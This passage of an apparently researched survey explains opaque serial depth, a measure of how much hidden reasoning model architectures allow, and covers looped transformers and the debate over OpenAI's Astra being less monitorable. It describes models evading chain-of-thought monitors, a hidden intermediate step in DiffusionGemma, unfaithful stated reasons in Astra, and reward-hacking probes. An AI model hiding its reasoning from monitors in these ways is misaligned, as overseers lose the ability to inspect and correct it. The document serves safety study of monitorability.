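| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model. Most of Gemma 3's attention layers attend to a fixed window, so only the few with full attention contribute to the term with $T$.

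The researchers also wrote a program that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds. For these four models, its results are 27% to 29% higher than the hand calculations. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. Their example had a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it had only 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while Gemma has 48 layers and a context of 128,000. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later reported the opposite pattern using the same program, with bounds of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary one with 31 billion.

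### How depth grows with the length of the text

The growth rates follow from counting the sums on the longest path. Let $L$ be the number of layers and $D$ the number of values in a hidden vector. A transformer layer adds up about $D$ values a few times, and its attention adds up contributions from $T$ tokens. This gives a depth of about $\log T + \log D$ per layer, or

$$L(\log T + \log D)$$

for all $L$ layers, leaving out constant factors.

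In a model with recurrent layers instead of attention, a path can go up to the next layer or across to the next token. It can go up at most $L$ times and across at most $T$ times, and each move has a depth of about $\log D$. The total is

$$(L+T)\log D$$

With continuous thoughts, as in Coconut, the path can also go from the top layer back to the bottom, so it can run through all $L$ layers again for every thought. The table compares the three rates for 48 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The last row is for the case where every token is a thought.

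| Design | Growth rate | 1,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L (log T + log D) | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Recurrent layers | (L + T) log D | 12,600 | 12 million |
| Continuous thoughts | L T (log T + log D) | 1.1 million | 1.5 billion |

If a model stores hidden vectors from one conversation and reads them in the next, its opaque serial depth has no bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$, because each stored vector can build on earlier ones.

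A computation can grow longer with every token even when the state has a fixed size, because the size limits how much information is carried forward but not how many times the network has processed it. After 1,000 tokens, a state of 100 numbers has gone through 1,000 updates, each of which depended on the result of the one before. A transformer's key-value cache grows with every token, but no chain of entries that depend on one another is longer than the number of layers.

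Some recurrent networks have a shortcut that avoids most of this growth. In the two-bit network, each input has a four-row lookup table that gives the next state for each current state, and we can merge the lookup tables for two neighbouring inputs into one of the same size. By repeatedly merging in pairs, we can process 1,000 inputs in ten rounds. This is impractical for larger states, since a state of 100 numbers at 32 bits each would need a lookup table with 2³²⁰⁰ rows. Linear recurrences have a shortcut even with large states, because two linear updates always combine into one. A Mamba model is therefore only moderately deeper than a similar transformer, although in use it normally updates its state one token at a time. The full rate in the table of growth rates applies only when the updates are nonlinear and the state is too large for a lookup table.

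### Redwood Research's standard for readable text

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points count as readable. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through a point, or considering what training rewarded there. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second suggestion into a fixed standard. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Redwood Research published a first version on its blog in September 2026. A point counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

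1. Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, or that have a simple fixed meaning such as "end of text". This excludes hidden vectors, mixtures of several tokens and newly invented tokens.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own hidden vectors.

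Training must also not pass gradients back through the tokens, since this would adjust the tokens to suit the next layers whether or not people could still understand them. A developer can check all of this from the model's design and training plan before training it.

For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, hidden vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth under this standard is roughly

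$$L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

Most of this depth comes from six sums on the longest path through each layer. Three of them add up about $d$ numbers each and have a combined depth of $3\log_2 d$. The other three add up $4d$ numbers (depth $\log_2 d + 2$), the roughly 128 numbers in an attention head (depth 7), and contributions from all $S$ tokens (depth $\log_2 S$). Smaller operations add another 8. For Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. If the same model fed its top-layer vector back into its first layer for 1,000 tokens, its depth would be about 2.6 million.

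Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no open model that reasons in text has a depth of more than 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. By its 300th token, a model that feeds its vector back would gain as much depth as this growth would add in nearly 30 years.

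### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Two recent open models have much more depth per layer than the rest. One of them, Kimi K3, uses a linear recurrence called Kimi Delta Attention in many of its layers. The shortcut for linear updates keeps its depth from growing in proportion to the length of the text, but combining the updates still takes more steps than ordinary attention. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, though less so than if Kimi K3 had reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

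They regard the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in their measure. Each of the model's 61 layers runs a procedure twice to repeatedly rescale a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. The procedure takes only 16 numbers as input and has no learned parameters, so it couldn't do any hidden reasoning.

However, something in the model besides the rescaling must also require many steps in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues report that without the rescaling, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter. Since the rescaling alone accounts for 12,200 steps, the remaining path must have more than 9,000, or about 150 per layer. But the formula gives fewer than 100 per layer, even with vectors of 16,384 numbers and a text of a million tokens.

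### Why the two papers' numbers can't be compared

For Gemma 3 1B at the same maximum context, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind give a bound of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood give 1,954. Both papers treat the model's tokens as readable, so the difference comes from how they count steps. In Redwood's version, a single gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values. Multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the results and replacing a negative total with 0 therefore takes one gate under Redwood's rules, compared with three in a row under DeepMind's. Redwood's gates can also take two 16-bit numbers packed into each 32-bit value, and the Redwood researchers ran some calculations in parallel to take them off the longest path.

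A depth figure therefore means little without the rules used to count it. Redwood recommends that companies report depth as a multiple of a known open model's depth, calculating both the same way.

### What the measure leaves out

Depth is an upper bound on the sequential computation a design can do, but a trained model may do much less. For solutions averaging 420 tokens, the full-bandwidth transformer could reproduce nearly all its predictions in three parallel passes, so its depth was about 140 times what these solutions needed.

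A low figure also doesn't guarantee that harmful reasoning will show up in the text. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and a model can write misleading text. The argument for the measure applies to actions that need long planning, such as escaping a company's control. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do only with a chain of thought. These experiments support the argument, but nobody has yet shown across a range of designs that monitorability falls as depth rises.

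Another limitation is that Redwood decides what counts as readable before training. If later training makes the chain of thought garbled, the text still counts as readable and the depth doesn't change. The notes in Delethink therefore count as readable even if the model develops a shorthand that nobody else can follow. The standard does exclude text that training has strongly optimised to encode hidden vectors, as in the early natural language autoencoders whose descriptions became garbled. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible text but worried that companies might then train their models to write clean English that no longer reflected the models' reasoning.

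The measure also largely ignores how much state a model carries. A chain of 1,000 nonlinear updates gets about the same score whether it passes on a vector of 2,048 numbers or one of 4,096, since doubling the width adds only one step to each sum. The measure can also miss the effect of communication between models. If agents that already reason in hidden vectors start exchanging vectors instead of words, much more hidden computation can go into a joint plan, but the longest path may barely change. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure for this, the total computation in a group of models that interact without readable text.

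A hidden state can be readable even if it isn't text. Researchers could decode the Sokoban network's plan square by square, for example. A model's opaque serial depth can change enormously depending on whether decoded states count as readable.

### DiffusionGemma at 28.6 times and 1.1 times the depth

DiffusionGemma is a version of Gemma 4 26B that writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token at that position.

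Engels and colleagues calculated the depth under two assumptions. If the vectors are unreadable, a path can run through all 48 steps, and the depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4. If the vectors are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the higher bound is typically about three times too large.

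To find out which figure is more appropriate, the researchers removed information from the vectors and tested the model on coding, mathematics and science. It did as well as before when each vector kept only the eight most probable words, or only words with a probability above 3%. They then compared the words above 3% with the finished text for 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these words matched or resembled a word in the finished text within ten places of the same position. The vectors therefore seem to hold mostly early guesses at the text.

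This is a causal intervention, and it shows the model rarely needs anything else in the vectors. But the shortened vectors kept the exact probabilities of the remaining words, so they still carried numbers as well as words. The guesses are also harder to follow than a sentence, because a block with just two candidates at each position has 2²⁵⁶ possible readings. Redwood's standard excludes mixtures of tokens, so Sheffield and colleagues still assign DiffusionGemma a high depth. They also predict that decoding hidden states will work less well in larger models.

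Engels and colleagues found one case in which the finished text left out a step the model had used. They asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor could see the 3 only in the intermediate steps.

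Monitors that read only the finished text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4 on a set of monitorability tests. But the answers were usually many blocks long, and DiffusionGemma passes only ordinary text from one block to the next, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a block. Engels and colleagues caution that the results may depend on how Google trained this model, and that a similar model trained heavily for correct answers might have less readable vectors.

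### Proposals to report depth and prefer readable designs

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the range of opaque serial depth across their most capable general-purpose models. The reports would also cover internal models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it. Outside evaluators could check the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the designs.

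Besides measuring opaque serial depth, Redwood Research asks companies to test whether models can learn to complete a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. Outside experts would review the results and run their own tests. Companies would also publish a policy on which designs they consider risky and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, goes further by recommending that developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until other methods of inspection offer similar insight. Its issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability applies this recommendation only "all else equal" and says that other considerations may override it. A developer that expects a large gain from hidden recurrence could therefore adopt it and still claim to follow the recommendation.

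Engels and colleagues accept that the information lost at each written token gives developers a reason to pass vectors forward, but they think pretraining makes reasoning in words hard to improve on without much more training. In the full-bandwidth transformer, feeding back a vector brought only modest gains, so a billion-parameter model loses little without it. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the strongest models.

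Linear recurrence saves hybrid models such as Kimi-Linear most of the memory they would need for a long text, and it increases opaque serial depth only moderately. This gives it a stronger practical case than feeding vectors back, which would add much more hidden computation. A rule against all recurrent designs would give up the memory saving to prevent the smaller increase.

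## Looped transformers and the dispute over OpenAI's Astra

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, add hidden computation in a more limited way than designs that feed a vector back from one token to the next. Few people outside research paid attention to looped transformers until September 2026, when a news outlet reported that OpenAI had used the design in GPT-6 Astra. A dispute followed over whether people could still monitor such a model by reading its chain of thought.

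### How Huginn repeats its layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two input layers turn tokens into vectors, four middle layers form the block that repeats, and two output layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. If $e$ is what the input layers produce for a token and $R$ is the repeated block, the state after loop $i$ is

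$$s_i = R(e,\, s_{i-1})$$

The block also attends to earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out. The state starts as random numbers and stays the same size regardless of how many loops the model runs. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

The block receives $e$ again in every loop because later loops would otherwise have no input to move the state towards. For example, suppose the correct result for an input of 6 is 6, and each loop moves the state halfway towards the input. A state that starts at 0 goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and one that starts at 10 goes to 8, 7 and 6.5, so both approach 6. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's states followed similar paths from different random starts.

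During training, the program drew the number of loops at random, with an average of 32. Most draws were below the average and a few were far above it. This prepared the model to work with different numbers of loops, so users could choose the number later. To save memory, the program computed gradients through only the last few loops.

Two earlier runs failed. In the first, each loop mixed the tokens' vectors together until the model had the same hidden state for every token. In the second, the model predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32, because it had learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop. Different normalisation and a lower learning rate solved both problems. The second failure shows that a model can have loops in its design and gain nothing from them.

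### Results by loop count

To measure what the loops contribute, Geiping and colleagues also trained a model of the same design with a single pass through the middle layers. They stopped this comparison at 180 billion tokens and trained Huginn on about 800 billion. The first three tests below are multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%. GSM8K scores use the more lenient of two scoring rules.

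| Model | Training tokens | Loops when tested | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without looping | 180B | 1 | 46.4% | 27.0% | 37.3% | 2.2% |
| Huginn, early version | 180B | 1 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Huginn, early version | 180B | 32 | 53.6% | 29.2% | 48.8% | 10.2% |
| Huginn, final version | 800B | 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
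| Huginn, final version | 800B | 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 65.2% | 42.1% |

Huginn's final version was hardly better than the early one when both ran with one loop, so nearly all its improvement over the last 600 billion training tokens depends on looping.

The number of useful loops varies with the task. On HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday descriptions continue, scores mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while scores in school mathematics and coding improved with more. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the benefit ended after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Extra loops therefore seem to help the model use the information in its prompt.

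Looping improves a model's recall of facts much less than its reasoning. On a set of science questions that need a background fact, Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt supplied the fact. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes a more direct test in *Beyond Parameters* (2025). In that test, looping left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged but improved performance on mathematics problems with several steps.

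Geiping and colleagues say that looping helped most on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge and less on SciQ, which mainly tests recall of scientific facts. Their scores only partly support this. After training on 180 billion tokens, looping added 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge and 7.4 on SciQ, but the unlooped model was barely above chance on ARC-Challenge, so the smaller gain roughly doubled its margin over guessing.

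The comparison holds the number of stored weights fixed but not the amount of computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same text. The results show that loops can improve performance without adding weights, but not whether a larger model would have performed better with the same computation.

### Ouro, Nanbeige and Loopie

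Newer models use far fewer loops than Huginn. According to Raschka, ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its whole stack of layers four times, and Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its stack twice. The figures for a third model, Loopie, come from an online essay, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, and are less reliable because its author had a language model summarise the literature and had not read most of the papers.

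| Model | Parameters | Stored layers | Loops | Layers each token passes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5B | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 on average | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2 | 3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie | 20B, about 2B active per token | not given | 2 | not given |

Fewer loops don't always mean less depth. Ouro sends each token through more layers than Huginn because it repeats a much longer stack.

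Looping reduces the number of weights Nanbeige has to store by about 43%. About a quarter of its 3 billion parameters are in the embedding and output layers, which leaves 2.25 billion for the 22 layers that run twice. An ordinary model with 44 separate layers of the same size would have 0.75 + 4.5 = 5.25 billion parameters. Looping saves almost no computation, because each token still goes through 44 layers. It doesn't shrink the key-value cache either, because the two loops produce different keys and values and the model has to keep both.

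The Nanbeige team tried sharing one cache between the two loops. This halved the cache, but the model did worse, so they released the version with separate caches. They also found that a third loop brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable. Training with loops from the start worked better than adding them to a finished model.

None of this shows whether looping is worthwhile when the computation is held equal. The best evidence in Raschka's survey is *SMELT* (2026), which ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation. The researchers added other parameters until the total size matched that of an ordinary model, and adjusted the attention heads to keep the caches comparable. They estimate from curves fitted to models with up to 54 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) that the looped version needs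 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text as well as the ordinary one. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), which lets each token take a different number of loops, had more mixed results. An ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, while the looped design matched or beat it in most comparisons at larger sizes.

According to the essay's summary, Loopie's developers also claim to have overcome an older finding that extra parameters help more than extra loops at equal computation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, gives a far larger saving of 50% to 90% of computing power, but names no study. A gain the size *SMELT* estimates would still interest any company that spends heavily on training.

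### Ten loops and five cache slots

Storing a separate cache for each loop takes a lot of memory when a model loops many times. At 32 loops, Huginn would store keys and values for 132 layers per token, so Geiping and colleagues tried giving the repeated block a fixed number of cache slots. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Huginn was not trained to do this, but its score on a conversation test did not fall.

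This economy has a side effect on depth. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. Loops 1 and 6 use slot 1, loops 2 and 7 use slot 2, and so on. By the time the model has finished a token, its slots hold the results of these loops:

| Slot | First written by | Overwritten by | What the next token finds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop 1 | Loop 6 | Loop 6 |
| 2 | Loop 2 | Loop 7 | Loop 7 |
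| 3 | Loop 3 | Loop 8 | Loop 8 |
| 4 | Loop 4 | Loop 9 | Loop 9 |
| 5 | Loop 5 | Loop 10 | Loop 10 |

When the model starts loop 1 of the second token, it reads slot 1 and gets a result that already had five loops of work behind it. It works on this result for five more loops and stores the outcome in slot 1 at loop 6, where the third token will find it at loop 1. Each new token can therefore add five loops to the chain. The longest chain over $n$ tokens is

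$$10 + 5(n-1)$$

loops, which is 15 for two tokens and 5,005 for 1,000. With ten separate slots, loop 1 could read only what loop 1 had stored for earlier tokens, loop 2 only what loop 2 had stored, and the longest chain would stay at ten.

The model still writes a word after every ten loops, but the chain runs through the cache and bypasses the words. A limit on loops per token therefore doesn't limit opaque serial depth over the whole text. (The chain grows only while the model writes. When it reads a prompt, it normally processes all the tokens together, so they are all at the same loop at the same time.)

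Geiping and colleagues point out that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests. They also tried a more direct link, starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers. The model then needed one or two fewer loops before its predictions settled. This is the same idea as Coconut's continuous thoughts, without the special training. Neither experiment shows that Huginn reasoned at length across tokens. The design allows a chain of 5,005 loops, but a model might need training to use it.

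### Paths and probes inside the loops

Inspecting a loop is difficult because the state after loop 5 or loop 20 has no agreed meaning. Geiping and colleagues recorded Huginn's state after every loop and plotted its movement along the few directions in which it varied most. The state settled at a fixed point for many tokens, but it moved in circles for the "3" in a mathematics problem about a three-egg omelette and drifted steadily in one direction for the word "wrong" in another prompt. They suggest this drift could help the model count its loops. Context also mattered, since the state followed different paths for three identical dots in one sentence.

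These plots show how the state moves, but not what it represents. Circular patterns also occur in ordinary transformers that have learned arithmetic, but nobody has shown that Huginn uses its circles to calculate. The researchers chose only a few examples by hand, and did not change a path to see whether the answer changed.

If a looped transformer stops as soon as two successive loops give nearly the same prediction, the number of loops indicates how long it took to settle on that prediction. Huginn took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for questions about high school mathematics. An inspector can use the loop count to see where the model uses more computation, but not what it computes.

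Probes, the obvious next step, can easily mislead, as Fatima shows in *When Depth Adds Nothing*. She used reinforcement learning to train a looped model of 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to get the reward. She then trained linear probes on the state at every loop, and all of them scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is chance.

The probes only had to detect the leak in the input, and the loops added nothing to that signal, so the result doesn't show that probes can read cheating from inside a model's loops. Probes on the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input embedding, which is computed before the loops run. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99.

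The Sokoban network passed this kind of control, because probes did much worse on the picture of the board than on the network's memory. Fatima recommends that every study of probes on looped models include this comparison. Her result covers one tiny model and one kind of exploit, and she names three other kinds where she expects the loops to matter.

### The first report on Astra and OpenAI's reply

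On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report's source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, who called the technique recurrent depth. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information also reported that the technique resembled Huginn's and that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

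Safety researchers reacted strongly. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on social media that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wrote that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He also called the method fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the post.

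If Pachocki counted depth in the usual way, his figure rules out a model that loops hundreds of times through a stack as deep as GPT-4's. But he did not say how he counted, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. He also did not say whether the figure covers one token or a whole text, and the example with five cache slots shows how much the two can differ. He did not compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, either. If Sol is one of the frontier models he meant, it could have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra could have twice GPT-4's depth, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol.

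Some later coverage, including Kahn's, states as fact that Astra uses looping. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique. That would come close to a confirmation, but Pachocki's quoted words don't mention looping. Kahn also wrongly describes the final answer as the only readable output of a looped model. A looped model can write out its reasoning as any other model does. Raschka, writing after the release, thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping but stresses that OpenAI has not confirmed it. A model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

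### Lower monitorability in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on September 3, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. In the main tests, Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The score counts both the cases the monitor catches and those it correctly clears.

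| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row came from shorter chains of thought. Astra more often wrote very little or nothing before answering, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests.

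It stayed open in two. In one, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed independent of that opinion, so more text would not have helped the monitor. However, Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion more often in its final answers, which explains part of the improvement in the second row.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, even on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. It cites UK AI Security Institute evaluations suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Because Astra needs written reasoning less, it can and does write less of it, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

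### Whether looping caused the drop

The main claims in the dispute rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information | One unnamed source |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | A company statement without a published calculation |
| It is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | The company's own tests |
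| It loops three or four times | *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* | A guess based on Pachocki's statement |
| Looping makes it reveal less of its thinking | The Information | No published test |

The last claim is plausible. Loops let a model do more computation before each word, so it may need to write fewer words, and short chains of thought were the main reason for Astra's lower scores. Astra's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning is also consistent with the claim.

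Both findings fit other explanations equally well. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so larger size and better training can both shorten a chain of thought. Astra also differs from Sol in more ways than its possible use of loops. Raschka thinks looping is unlikely to have contributed much.

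OpenAI's denials are narrower than they may seem. In the system card, the company says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater ability to control its own chain of thought when instructed to. It makes no such statement there about monitorability, which is measured separately. Pachocki's remark about reasons that don't depend on architecture does concern monitorability, but he described a general trend and gave no evidence.

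A direct test would compare the length and monitorability of chains of thought from two versions of a model with the same training but different numbers of loops. OpenAI could do this, but nobody has published such a comparison for Astra or any other model near its size. The full-bandwidth transformer provides limited evidence from a different kind of recurrence, since its fed-back vector shortened reasoning mainly before instruction tuning.

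### Whether OpenAI could raise the loop count later

Defenders of the design argue that looping is just another way to add layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs layers 2 and 3 three times. Each token passes through eight layers in total (1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4), so the model can do no more hidden steps than one with eight ordinary layers. AI companies have been adding ordinary layers for years with few complaints. The repeated layers may be slightly easier to understand because they share weights.

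This argument works for two finished models of equal depth, but Greenblatt worries that a looped model could be made deeper later. He suggested that Astra might have an adjustable number of loops, which OpenAI has set low for now and could raise with little or no further training. An ordinary model's depth is fixed when training starts, and extra layers make all of that training more expensive. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* accepts the argument at equal depth but still treats looped models as more worrying for this reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn, added that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

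The public models offer evidence for both sides. Huginn could run 64 loops after training with an average of 32, so the number can be raised after training. But Huginn's training included many different loop counts, and a model that always trained with two might not work well with ten. The gains from extra loops also shrink quickly. Nanbeige's developers did not think a third loop was worth the extra computation, and Huginn gained little on some tasks after eight. None of these models is close to Astra in size, so the most efficient number of loops at that scale is unknown outside the companies that have tried it.

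People also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an older proposal by Fabien Roger to set the limit at 100,000 serial operations without readable text. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so the limit would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving considers this far too generous. He says the circuit complexity experts he consulted agree that a depth limit guarantees little unless it is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is not a real limit.

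Even a twofold increase in depth may matter. The same essay cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without writing out its reasoning. If that relation held, a model with twice the depth could do tasks about six times as long. According to the essay, however, the experiments had several weaknesses, and repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

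Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether it could easily run Astra at greater depth, whether the model's unwritten reasoning had improved faster than the trend, and whether the design makes much deeper successors more likely. OpenAI's tests without written reasoning provide only a partial answer to the second question, and it is not reassuring. The other two have no public answer. Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture, but the system card's change log, which runs to September 29, lists no addition about it.
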